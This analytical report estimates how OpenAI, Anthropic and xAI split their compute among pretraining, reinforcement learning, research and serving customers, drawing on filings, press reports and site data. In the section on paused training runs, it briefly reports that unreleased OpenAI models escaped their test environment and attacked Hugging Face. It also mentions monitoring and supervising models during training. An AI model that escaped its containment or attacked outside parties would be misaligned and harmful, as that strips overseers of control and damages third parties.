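cost = number of chips × hours × price per chip-hour

It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

Combining the low ends of the ranges gives $130 million, and combining the high ends gives $1.2 billion. Both results are unlikely, because Epoch gave each number only a 10 per cent chance of being below its range and a 10 per cent chance of being above it.

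GPT-4.5's final run thus took only about 6 per cent of OpenAI's computing bill for 2024, even though OpenAI must have had high hopes for larger pretraining when it started the run. Such a small share is therefore normal at a company that believes in larger pretraining, and can't show that a company has stopped believing in it.

### Final training runs as a share of R&D

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the companies' released models. They matched each period of spending with models released about three months later.

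| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For most models, Denain and Wu started from an estimate of the training compute and converted it into money:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

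Across the assumed ranges for utilisation and price, the highest estimated cost of the same run is almost five times the lowest.

MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three because it depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. Denain and Wu think this is too low, because they could remove the cost of training Hailuo but not the cost of the research behind it. Z.ai's share may be too high, because the company's figure for R&D compute excludes hardware it owned.

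The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Engineers keep the chips busy during a final run, whereas experiments involve waiting, debugging and failed jobs. If final runs reached 30 per cent utilisation and everything else 15 per cent, final runs that took a tenth of the spending would account for 18 per cent of the operations.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from others what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not. With three companies and such wide ranges, the comparison supports few firm conclusions, but it makes it unlikely that OpenAI's low share in 2024 was a fluke.

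Much of the remaining R&D compute may also have gone to pretraining, since Epoch's $390 million figure excludes preparatory experiments. If OpenAI had spent two dollars on preparation for every dollar on the final run, a ratio made up for illustration, GPT-4.5 would have cost nearly $1.2 billion, or almost a quarter of the year's spending on R&D compute. The final run's share of that spending is therefore a minimum for pretraining's share.

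### OpenAI's growing bill for customers

In 2025 inference became a much larger part of OpenAI's costs. OpenAI's revenue was about $13.1 billion, and it reportedly kept 33 per cent after paying for inference. Sevilla and colleagues calculate from these figures that inference cost about $8.8 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI's whole cloud bill for the year was $16 billion. If both figures are right, inference made up 55 per cent of that bill.

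Other estimates are lower. Sevilla and colleagues themselves assumed 40 per cent when they divided OpenAI's staff costs between research and operations. If OpenAI spent about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, as projected, inference would account for about half. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which leaked to the press, allow a rough check of the total. Cape Fear Advisors reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of that to Microsoft. Some of the money was probably Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, but the payments are consistent with a cloud bill of about $16 billion.

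Nearly half of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025 went to serving free users. The Information reported that the company spent more than $8 billion on inference that year, about $4.5 billion of it on paying users. The remaining sum, roughly $4 billion, is ten times the estimated cost of GPT-4.5's final training run. OpenAI could probably have afforded a much larger pretraining run in 2025 by limiting free use, though it would have lost users to its rivals and might not have had a suitable cluster.

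OpenAI still spent heavily on development. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 in December, it earned $6 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion on inference, which left $2 billion. In the four months before GPT-5's release, it had spent about $5 billion on R&D, more than twice that amount. A company with these results would cut its research unless it expected a good deal from its next models. That expectation could rest on reinforcement learning as easily as on pretraining.

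OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. This covers serving customers as well as research. If half goes to R&D and one final training run takes 8 per cent of that half, about GPT-4.5's share in 2024, the run would cost $2 billion, five times as much as GPT-4.5's. Computing has also become about 30 per cent cheaper each year, so the run would have eight or nine times the compute. A company whose budget grows this fast can do far larger pretraining runs without giving pretraining a larger share of the budget.

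### Anthropic's two first halves

At Anthropic, by contrast, the share of computing spending that went to serving customers fell. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. In the first half of 2026 alone it spent $8.95 billion. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion of this, or at most 27 per cent by Tom's Hardware's calculation, down from at most 44 per cent in the first half of 2025.

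Anthropic does not state how much was left for training, research and internal use. Tom's Hardware estimated at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent, for the first half of 2026, after subtracting the cost of serving paying customers and up to $640 million for free access to Claude. The table counts free users as customers for both companies, so its serving shares for Anthropic are higher than the 27 and 44 per cent above.

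| Company and period | All computing | Serving users | R&D and internal use | Serving share | R&D ÷ serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $5.0 billion | 26% | 2.8 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16 billion | $8.8 billion | $7.2 billion | 55% | 0.8 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $1.14 billion | $1.20 billion | 49% | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $3.02 billion | $5.93 billion | 34% | 2.0 |

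Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold year on year between the two half-years, but the cost of serving paying customers rose only 2.3-fold. Spending on training, research and internal use rose almost fivefold and accounted for 71 per cent of the increase in computing costs.

Anthropic chose to keep about two thirds of its computing for itself when it could have given customers more. In the prospectus for its share listing, it wrote that it had consistently worked in conditions where "customer demand exceeds available compute", and it described its computing as one pool that all kinds of work share. So its researchers were not just using what was left over from computing ordered for customers, which Amodei has described as something that can happen when a company overestimates its sales.

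That choice seems to have cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. In the first half of 2026, it earned $6.84 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing for paying customers. If it had moved $1 billion of computing from research to customers and sold it at the same rate, it would have earned almost $7 billion more. It probably couldn't have sold that much at full price, and it would have paid some of the money to partners in fees. Even so, the sum is large enough to support Rao's claim that Anthropic protects a minimum amount of computing for developing models.

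Six-month averages can mislead, however, because customers mostly work during the day. If serving them took 60 per cent of the chips for eight hours a day and 20 per cent for the other sixteen, the average would be 33 per cent, close to Anthropic's figure. Customers could then be short of computing every afternoon while researchers had most of the chips every night. Part of the research share would be night-time computing that Anthropic couldn't have sold.

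Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute contracts in the third quarter, which turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company could have avoided much of this expense by taking enough chips from its researchers. Its unwillingness to do so suggests that it protects a minimum amount of compute for research.

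### Computing that the accounts leave out

Some customers use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, which may pay for the chips itself. Epoch AI estimates that including this computing would raise each developer's total by roughly 25 per cent. All of the increase would go to serving customers, which would then take about 64 per cent of OpenAI's computing in 2025. If the same increase still applied in the first half of 2026, serving would take about 47 per cent of Anthropic's computing instead of 34. Anthropic's apparent preference for research may therefore be partly a result of cloud companies paying for some of the chips that serve its customers.

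Accounts are a poorer guide to training at the companies that own most of their chips. Google has said that about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside companies as well as business users of its Gemini models. Google DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as recommendation systems. According to outside estimates, Meta in mid-2025 split its chips about equally between advanced AI models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Much of either company's spending on AI equipment is therefore unrelated to training a leading language model. SpaceX's spending is an even weaker sign of its own training plans, because it rents so much of its computing to Anthropic.

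### What R&D includes

None of these figures separates pretraining from other R&D compute. Anthropic warned investors that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. But a failed pretraining run could look identical in the accounts to a successful series of RL experiments that cost the same.

The accounts also don't show how much of the R&D work is inference. In Microsoft's largest RL job, 84 per cent of the chips generated rollouts. If half of Anthropic's $5.93 billion went to RL with the same split of chips, generating rollouts would have cost about $2.5 billion, more than serving all its paying customers. All inference would then make up over 60 per cent of Anthropic's computing, although its users account for only a third. A site with mostly inference equipment could therefore be a research site.

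The computing used by internal agents also counts as R&D. Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a commentary on the prospectus, thezvi describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI would do the work of improving AI. If Anthropic succeeds, its agents will need more computing as the company grows, and none of that computing has to go towards a larger pretraining run.

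Agents were probably not yet the main use in the first half of 2026. For them to account for a fifth of the $5.93 billion, Anthropic's staff would have had to use half as much computing as all its paying customers combined. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so that would average over $1,200 of computing per employee per day. A few engineers running large groups of agents might use that much, but such a high average seems unlikely. Agents that run experiments also start training jobs, and the cost of those jobs counts as research whether a person or an agent starts them.

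### Why training and inference might cost the same

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a theoretical reason to expect a company to spend similar amounts on the two. It starts from the fact that developers can often get the same quality of answer either by training a model for longer or by having a less trained model do more work on each question, for instance by writing several answers and choosing the best. A 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson found that each such technique lets a developer cut either training or inference compute roughly tenfold by increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold.

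Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it uses ten times as much for training, it can run a model of the same quality with a tenth of the inference compute. The total falls from 101 units to 20, with 10 for training and 10 for inference.

Epoch generalises this to other rates of exchange. Let T be the compute for training and I the compute for inference, and suppose that multiplying T by 10ᵝ allows the company to divide I by 10ᵅ. If it moves some distance t along this trade, its total becomes

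T × 10ᵝᵗ + I × 10⁻ᵅᵗ

The original split is the cheapest one only if a tiny move in either direction saves nothing. That requires βT = αI, and so

training's share = α ÷ (α + β)

If ten times the training compute cuts inference compute tenfold, the two rates are equal and training gets half of the total. If it cuts inference compute a hundredfold, α is 2, β is 1, and training gets two thirds. One side would get ten times as much compute as the other only if its rate were ten times as high, and Epoch sees no evidence of so large a difference.

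All four periods in the table pass this test, since R&D spending was 0.8 to 2.8 times serving costs. But the test is easy to pass, because any training share between about 9 and 91 per cent passes. The accounts also don't quite measure the theory's T and I, which are the cost of training one model and the cost of running that model. OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on final training runs in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, a ratio of about 0.3, which also passes.

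A high R&D share can also result from optimism about sales. A company trains models this year for next year's customers, so if it expects rapid growth, it should spend more on training than its current customers seem to justify. Anthropic's $1.20 billion for R&D and internal use in the first half of 2025 was close to what it spent on users at the time, but only about 40% of what it spent on them a year later.

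Epoch names several weaknesses in its argument. The known techniques for reducing inference may run out, which would leave inference dominant. Inference also depends more on memory speed than training does, so each operation is more expensive. Finally, the theory assumes that developers can foresee demand, which they can't.

The argument is more useful for understanding customer demand as an explanation for large sites. A company that expects more customers has a reason to do larger training runs even if it has no interest in a more capable model. Suppose it starts with 1 unit of compute for training and 1 for inference, and its users then ask a hundred times as many questions. With the same model, inference would need 100 units. The company does better to train with 10 units and run the improved model with 10.

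Some of that extra training would be pretraining. One technique is to pretrain a smaller model on more text than would normally be efficient, which makes the model cheaper to run. According to the review, developers can use up to about 16 times as much compute on training to cut inference compute to a fifth. By the usual formula for training compute, such a model would need about 80 times as much text, and there isn't enough text for a leading developer to go that far. The company could use the compute for RL instead, although models trained to reason at length usually write more for each question, which makes them more expensive to serve.

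### Shares of a much larger budget

These percentages describe chips that the companies ordered well before they used them. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so between mid-2024 and mid-2025 it ordered most of what it used in early 2026. The $70.7 billion that it must pay in the year to September 2027 is nearly four times its annual bill at the rate of the first half of 2026.

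The division of that money could change a great deal. In a single year, the share spent on serving users fell by about 15 percentage points at Anthropic and rose by between 8 and 29 points at OpenAI, depending on the estimates. If Anthropic spends the $70.7 billion, keeps R&D at 66 per cent, and puts a tenth of R&D into final training runs and half of that tenth into pretraining, then pretraining would get $2.3 billion. If serving customers reduced R&D to 30 per cent, pretraining would still get about $1.1 billion, almost three times the estimated cost of GPT-4.5's final run. Anthropic could therefore afford a larger pretraining run under either division, but would have to decide whether it was worth more than further RL or experiments.

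## What the sites ran once they were working

A company that can afford a larger pretraining run may still choose not to do one, because the run would occupy chips that could be earning money from customers. The jobs a company ran on a working site are therefore better evidence of its beliefs than its statements about what the site was for. But each job reflects what the company believed when the job started, often a year or two after the company ordered the chips.

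OpenAI has named two models that it trained at Abilene, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and SpaceX has named one at Colossus 2, Grok 5.

### GPT-5.5 at Abilene

Oracle began delivering GB200 racks to OpenAI's Abilene site in June 2025. About a month later, OpenAI reported "early training and inference workloads" there, according to R&D World. OpenAI did not say how much of each the site was running.

On 12 March 2026, Altman told an infrastructure conference in Washington that OpenAI was training a model "on the first site in Abilene" that he thought would be the best in the world. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects statements about GPT-6, suggests he meant that model. He could equally have meant GPT-5.5, which OpenAI described seven weeks later as its smartest model.

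OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 "was trained at our flagship Stargate site in Abilene, Texas" and that the site runs GB200 systems on Oracle's cloud. The company did not mention pretraining or reinforcement learning.

Companies use "trained" for both pretraining and the later stages of training. Nvidia's Eassa wrote in *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA* that OpenAI had trained and deployed GPT-5.2 on GB200s and on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. But SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI built the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. GB200s reached data centres in large numbers only in 2025. If SemiAnalysis is right, and GPT-5.2 belongs to that series, OpenAI can only have used the GB200s for the later stages of training. Its work on GPT-5.5 at Abilene could also have been later-stage training.

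The type of chip doesn't show what a site ran, because GB200 racks are also used to serve OpenAI's models to users. Nvidia gave more than 10,000 of its employees access to GPT-5.5 on such racks, according to a daily.dev summary of its announcement.

Araujo and colleagues described a pretraining job on 75,000 GPUs. They didn't name the site or the model, but the job is better evidence that OpenAI was pretraining on a large scale by then.

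### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It said the model came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The site was almost certainly Abilene, since OpenAI's other Texas campuses were still under construction.

OpenAI did not say which chips it had used, but three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that it had trained Astra on "~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72". NVLink72 is Nvidia's name for the links that join 72 GPUs in a rack. Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến* took him to mean 100,000 complete systems. If each system were a rack, that would be 7.2 million GPUs, 18 times as many as the whole Abilene campus holds, so Huang must have been counting individual GPUs.

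An Abilene building holds 50,000 GPUs, so OpenAI must have used at least three buildings to train Astra. The run could still have fit within the roughly 131,000 GPUs that the network's standard design connects without another layer of switches. It needed only about a quarter of the planned campus, which was still unfinished. Two buildings' worth of chips were operating in the spring of 2026, and Oracle had delivered six buildings by September. If Astra used 100,000 GPUs while three to six buildings were working, it used between a third and two thirds of the working GPUs.

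Because OpenAI was short of chips, this choice meant giving up other uses for them. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said the company was so "compute bottlenecked" that it had to concentrate on fewer things, and gave the cancellation of Sora, its video generator, as an example.

The interviewer also asked whether Astra was "a new pre-train". Brockman replied that OpenAI was not discussing the model's internal details, and said only that this was its first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credited "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". OpenAI's Mark Chen credited years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and post-training, in a post quoted by Latent Space. Neither statement gives pretraining's share of the run.

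Only one reported statement links the 100,000 GPUs specifically to pretraining, and it is second-hand. ChatSlide's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived With GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cites Wikipedia for a remark to reporters by Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI. He reportedly called the run "by far" OpenAI's largest and said the company had pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs for the first time. The rest of the remark agrees with Brockman's and Axios' accounts, but neither uses the word "pretrained", and someone could have added it while paraphrasing.

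Clark's reported version is still the most likely. OpenAI had already pretrained on 75,000 GPUs, so a job on somewhat more than 100,000 would have been a modest increase. OpenAI would also be unlikely to call pretraining one of its big bets if it had reused an old pretrained model.

If OpenAI did pretrain Astra on that many chips, the run didn't have to last long to exceed GPT-4.5's. At 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, 100,000 GB200s carry out about 10²⁰ operations per second. They would reach the higher estimate for GPT-4.5 in

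(2 × 10²⁶ FLOP) ÷ (10²⁰ FLOP per second) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 23 days

The run's actual length is unknown. Infobae reports a length of 90 to 120 days and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, but gives no source for the duration. The cost range is roughly 100,000 chips multiplied by that duration and by Infobae's assumed price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour, so it isn't independent evidence of the run's size.

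Not all of Astra's training compute went to pretraining. Brockman said that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". Axios also reports that Astra was OpenAI's first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. Supervising models run inference, so the compute OpenAI counts as training probably includes a good deal of inference. OpenAI also uses inference to check how its models behave. In Astra's system card, a safety document, it listed "universal monitoring of full trajectories" among the precautions for developing and deploying such models.

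The interview also raises the possibility that hardware problems delayed a larger run. The interviewer had heard that Nvidia's new hardware was hard to get working, which might have delayed very large models, but supposed it was working now. Brockman answered "Yes, yes," though he may have been agreeing only with the last part. If the difficulties did cause delays, they account for some of the year and a half between GPT-4.5 and Astra, and OpenAI's apparent hesitation is weaker evidence that it had lost faith in pretraining.

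### Huang's 400,000 GPUs

Huang ended his post with the prediction "400K GPUs coming online next." The full text is in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. The Next Web (2026) reports that he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, the head of Crusoe, which built the Abilene campus. Lochmiller had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work).

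Huang did not say where the 400,000 GPUs would go. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"…AI 인프라 더 커진다*, pointed out that he also gave no purpose or date. Some outlets filled in a purpose for the GPUs. Infobae reported that Huang had announced a new stage of training with 400,000 GPUs running at once, which might fill the entire Texas campus. TechRadar, in *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*, took him to mean that OpenAI would need 400,000 GPUs to make bigger improvements.

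The number matches Abilene's total, so Infobae's guess about the site is reasonable. But Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings by 10 September, four days after the post, which left only about 100,000 GPUs still to come. Huang was either referring loosely to the whole campus or including chips bound for other sites. Even if he meant the whole campus, OpenAI could split it among several jobs, as it evidently did when it trained Astra on part of it. Huang also sells the chips, so he has an interest in drawing attention to how many more are coming.

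### The runs that OpenAI paused

OpenAI interrupted some of its training in August 2026, after several of its unreleased models escaped their test environment that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Astra was not one of those models, but OpenAI also stopped part of Astra's training, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI παρουσιάζει το Astra ως αφετηρία της εποχής AGI* (2026).

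On 19 August, TensorMax's *Astra Delayed* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its RL training for two weeks and put its largest planned frontier RL run on hold. Together, the two reports suggest that Astra was still in RL training a few weeks before its release. The "largest-ever training run" OpenAI advertised may therefore include RL, and some of the 100,000 GPUs may have generated rollouts part of the time.

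The paused run is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to do RL on a large scale. If OpenAI had treated RL as a short finishing stage, it would have had little reason to plan a run big enough to single out when it announced a pause. But the report describes only the largest *RL* run, and an even larger pretraining run could have been under way at the same time. OpenAI had an obvious reason to discuss RL in particular, because models learn to carry out long tasks on their own during RL, and its models had just done so in a dangerous way.

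### Colossus 2

Musk has been more open than OpenAI about the sizes of his models. On 8 April 2026 he listed seven models that his company was training at Colossus 2 at the same time, as reported by alby13 (2026), in *Hyper Scaling AI Large Language Models*. One was a generator of images and video. The other six were Grok language models:

| Parameters | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2 |
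| 1.5 trillion | 2 |
| 6 trillion | 1 |
| 10 trillion | 1 |

Musk reportedly added that pretraining the largest model would take about two months. alby13 is a personal blog whose posts are partly AI-generated, so the exact numbers warrant some caution.

SpaceX confirmed in the filing for its share listing that Grok 5 "is currently being trained at COLOSSUS II", a passage Willison (2026) quoted on 20 May. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so it is much stronger evidence than a blog post. The passage does not give Grok 5's size. alby13 assumes it is the model with 10 trillion parameters, but SpaceX could have meant one of the other models.

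If Musk's list is accurate, it is more direct evidence of larger pretraining than anything OpenAI has disclosed. RL changes the values of a model's weights but normally not their number. The Grok model in use at the time, Grok 4.20, had about 0.5 trillion parameters, so xAI would almost certainly have needed a new pretraining run to produce one with 10 trillion.

A mixture-of-experts model with 20 times as many parameters doesn't necessarily need 20 times the compute. The largest model also had to share the site with six others. Suppose that it had 110,000 GPUs, half of the first two groups installed at Colossus 2, for 60 days at 40 per cent utilisation. With 16-bit numbers, the total would be

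110,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is only slightly more than the estimate for all of Grok 4's training, although using 8-bit numbers could double the available compute. Without that doubling, a model that used an eighth of its parameters at a time could be trained on about 76 trillion tokens, or 61 per active parameter. The rough estimate for such models is 120, so xAI would have had a reason to train for longer or to give the model more of the site.

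xAI was training seven models at once, including two versions at each of the smaller sizes, which also suggests that it was still comparing designs. This is a different use of a site from a single run on every chip, but companies make such comparisons partly to decide how to design their largest runs.

Musk seems to have thought that Grok was too small to match its rivals. He said Grok 4.20 was half the size of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and a tenth the size of Claude Opus. His figures for Anthropic's models are unconfirmed, but they help explain his plans even if they are wrong. A developer who believes a competitor's best model is ten times as large has reason to pretrain a larger one, both to avoid falling behind and because they expect size to help.

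A run that began by early April and took two months would have finished pretraining by early June. In July, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run. A successful new run could still be missing from the list, because RL and testing can take months after pretraining and SpaceXAI doesn't have to publish how much compute a model took.

### Colossus 1 and its new tenant

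xAI built Colossus 1 to train Grok, then leased all of it to a competitor. In SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), the company announced on 6 May that Anthropic planned to use the chips to improve capacity for subscribers to Claude Pro and Claude Max, its paid plans for individuals. That is inference.

Anthropic described the same purpose, saying the extra computing would allow higher limits on the use of Claude Code and end the slower service that subscribers got at busy times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. It also promised developers higher limits for Claude Opus. Customers would have noticed if these limits had not changed, so the claim is easier to check than most claims about a cluster's purpose. Anthropic could still use spare chips for rollouts when customer demand falls overnight.

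Tom's Hardware blames the cluster's mixture of chips for xAI's decision to lease it. It relies mostly on a report from the South Korean investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, and puts the mixture at roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. In synchronous training, the faster GB200s have to wait for the slower chips at every update. Utilisation was reportedly 11 per cent, compared with 40 per cent or more at Meta and Google.

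SpaceXAI's announcement confirms part of this. It lists the same three chip types and a total of more than 220,000 chips, but does not give the number of each type or the utilisation.

The mixture alone can't explain a figure as low as 11 per cent. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates at the same speed, and a GB200 is about two and a half times as fast. If every chip had to work at the pace of an H100, the cluster would deliver

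220,000 ÷ (200,000 + 2.5 × 20,000) = 88%

of what it could do if no chip waited. Waiting would therefore reduce a normal utilisation of 40 per cent to about 35. xAI could have avoided even that loss by leaving the GB200s out of the run and using them for something else.

If the 11 per cent figure is correct, most of the loss must have come from elsewhere, such as breakdowns, poor software or idle chips. The figure may also cover RL, for which Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of only 5 to 20 per cent. The Tom's Hardware headline goes too far in claiming that xAI couldn't use the cluster to train Grok. The article itself calls Colossus 1 Grok's original cluster and reports that xAI has since moved its main training work to Colossus 2, which uses only Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

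xAI had a simpler reason to move, because the newer site was larger and faster. An older cluster loses much of its value for training the largest models once a better one is available, but it can still serve customers. A company that strongly believes in larger pretraining may therefore build a site for that purpose and use it for inference two years later. If OpenAI treats Abilene in the same way, an observer in 2029 could find a site full of customers' requests and wrongly conclude that OpenAI had never meant it for training.

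Anthropic's lease soon extended beyond Colossus 1. In the 20 May passage that Willison quotes, SpaceX described agreements for capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II" and said either side can end them on 90 days' notice. The passage does not give Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 or describe its work there.

The extension is mild evidence that SpaceX preferred renting out some of Colossus 2's chips to using them itself. It was training Grok 5 there and could have kept the rest of the site for a bigger run or more experiments. But the short notice period lets SpaceX take the chips back for a later model, so the lease doesn't show that it had given up on larger runs.

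### Amazon's and Google's sites

Less is known about what ran at New Carlisle, Amazon's campus for Anthropic. About 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running there in late October 2025. They could have been serving customers, generating rollouts or training the next model, since Anthropic uses Trainium chips for both training and inference.

Google has split the training of some Gemini models among several buildings or data centres, but it is not clear which of the campuses tracked by Epoch AI took part. Anthropic's new TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom will not start until 2027, so there is no record of its use yet.

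The table gives the confidence that each use took place.

| Site | Documented use | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Early training and inference in 2025 | High, though OpenAI gave no amounts |
| Abilene | Training GPT-5.5 | High, but the stage of training is unknown |
| Abilene | Training GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs | High |
| Abilene | Pretraining Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs | Medium, because Clark's remark is second-hand |
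| Colossus 2 | Training Grok 5 | High |
| Colossus 2 | Pretraining Grok models with up to 10 trillion parameters | Low to medium, because the list comes from a blog |
| Colossus 2 | Work for Anthropic | High that Anthropic rents capacity, but the work is unknown |
| Colossus 1 | Training Grok before the lease | High |
| Colossus 1 | Serving Claude's subscribers since May 2026 | Fairly high, since both companies announced it |
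| New Carlisle | Work for Anthropic | High, but the division between training and inference is unknown |
| Google's campuses in Ohio and Nebraska | Training Gemini | Low for any particular campus |
| Anthropic's new TPU sites | None before 2027 | Not applicable |

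## Whether building plans changed after GPT-4.5

Crusoe was already building the Abilene site, where OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Astra, five months before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. The choice of site therefore can't show what OpenAI believed after GPT-4.5's poor reception, though Astra's training run can. Decisions that companies made after GPT-4.5's release in February 2025 are a better test. If companies were building mainly for larger pretraining runs, and GPT-4.5 had convinced them that larger runs were no longer worthwhile, they should have cut their plans. Most of them ordered more instead, and although Microsoft did cut back, it had started doing so before GPT-4.5 came out.

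### GPT-4.5's release and withdrawal

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview" for developers and subscribers to its most expensive individual plan. In its announcement, OpenAI described the model as its largest and as an example of what more pretraining could do. OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o1 and o3-mini, are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. The company expected to combine the two approaches, using better pretrained models as "an even stronger foundation" for reasoning.

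The table shows some of the scores OpenAI published, in per cent.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| General knowledge in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |

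GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o on every test, so the extra training had clearly helped. But o3-mini, a smaller model, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.5 in maths. A researcher at OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that larger pretraining still worked and that reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to improve at maths.

GPT-4.5 was also very expensive to use. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. GPT-4.1, released that April, cost $2 and $8. Altman had tried to lower expectations on the day GPT-4.5 was released, writing that it "won't crush benchmarks", according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025).

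GPT-4.5 disappointed many observers, and Transformer reports that its release seemed to reinforce growing scepticism about scaling inside AI companies. Some disagreed, and the newsletter article *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* concluded that there was "still more juice to be squeezed out of bigger models".

OpenAI soon announced in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers on 14 July 2025, saying that GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many important tasks and was much cheaper and faster. GPT-4.1 scored 54.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, well above GPT-4.5's 38.0. GPT-4.5 was still ahead on science questions, by 69.5 to 66.3 per cent in that comparison, and on OpenAI's own test of following difficult instructions. Some developers objected to losing GPT-4.5, and OpenAI told VentureBeat that the model would remain available in ChatGPT.

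The withdrawal shows that GPT-4.5 was too expensive to serve for what it offered, not that OpenAI had given up on large pretrained models. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, it warned that it might not keep the model in the API for long because it had to balance supporting current models with building future ones.

### The order of decisions

Before releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI ran safety tests and asked people to compare the model's answers with GPT-4o's, so it must have seen results by early 2025 and perhaps in 2024. The Stargate announcement of January 2025 is therefore hard to classify, because it came before GPT-4.5's release but OpenAI may already have known about the model's weaknesses.

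The timeline below is divided at GPT-4.5's public release. The dates for Abilene and New Carlisle come from Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Crusoe applies for a permit to build a 360 MW power plant at Abilene |
| September 2024 | Crusoe starts the first two buildings at Abilene; Amazon starts New Carlisle for Anthropic at about the same time |
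| Second half of 2024 | Microsoft begins to give up planned leases |
| December 2024 | Crusoe orders ten gas turbines for Abilene; Meta announces its Louisiana site |
| January 2025 | OpenAI and SoftBank announce Stargate |
| **27 February 2025** | **OpenAI releases GPT-4.5** |
| March 2025 | Crusoe starts the third and fourth buildings at Abilene; xAI buys the Colossus 2 warehouse |
| June 2025 | Crusoe buys 19 more turbines |
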